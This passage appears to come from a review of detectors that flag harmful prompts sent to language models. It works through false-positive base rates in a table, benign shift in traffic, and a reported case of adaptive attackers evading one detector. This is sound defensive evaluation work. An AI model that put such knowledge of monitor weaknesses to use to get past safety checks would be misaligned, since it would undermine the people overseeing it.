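Entropy also trended in different directions across models, falling over the course of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rising in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues had to estimate the direction for each model from data, and they could not have done so from normal inputs alone. A two-sided score like Llorente-Saguer's might avoid the need for this estimate.

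All these tests use fixed sets of inputs, and Chen and colleagues report that attackers who adapted their prompts to the protected model evaded their detector.

### How many flags would be correct

Even without benign shift or adaptive attackers, most flags are false when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are harmful. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector raises 49,995 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones. If it catches 61.5% of the harmful inputs, which is LearnedMask-LoRA's average on the five larger models, about 62 flags are correct, or one in 814. Even if it caught every harmful input, only one flag in 501 would be correct.

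| False positive rate | Harmful inputs caught | False alarms per million inputs | Correct flags per million inputs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.5% | 49,995 | 62 | 1 in 814 |
| 5% | 100% | 49,995 | 100 | 1 in 501 |
| 1% | 31.3% | 9,999 | 31 | 1 in 320 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 1 in 3 |

The third row uses the average catch rate of Feng and colleagues' guard model on unfamiliar kinds of failure. The guard model catches half as many harmful inputs as the detector in the first row, but its flags are more than twice as likely to be correct. The last row is hypothetical. The threshold for a 0.01% false positive rate would be hard to set reliably with the data in these experiments, because only about four of 41,000 held-out normal inputs would lie above it.

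Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs hide this problem. One of the contrastive detectors for LLaVA caught 94.1% of attacks and flagged 10.1% of harmless inputs, so about 90% of its flags were correct on a balanced test. If one input in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 1,070 would be correct.

Benign shift makes the ratio worse. Suppose 10% of harmless traffic is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 62% of those unfamiliar inputs, as FreqMask-KM did on Gemma. The overall false positive rate then rises from 5% to 10.7%. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator may respond by loosening the threshold, which also lets more harmful inputs through.

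A detector with so many false alarms cannot reasonably block inputs by itself, but it can select which ones to examine further. In the first row of the table, the flagged 5% of traffic contains harmful inputs at about 12 times the overall rate. A slower classifier or a human reviewer could examine only those inputs, with a twentieth of the work of examining everything, but would not see the 38 harmful inputs that the detector missed.
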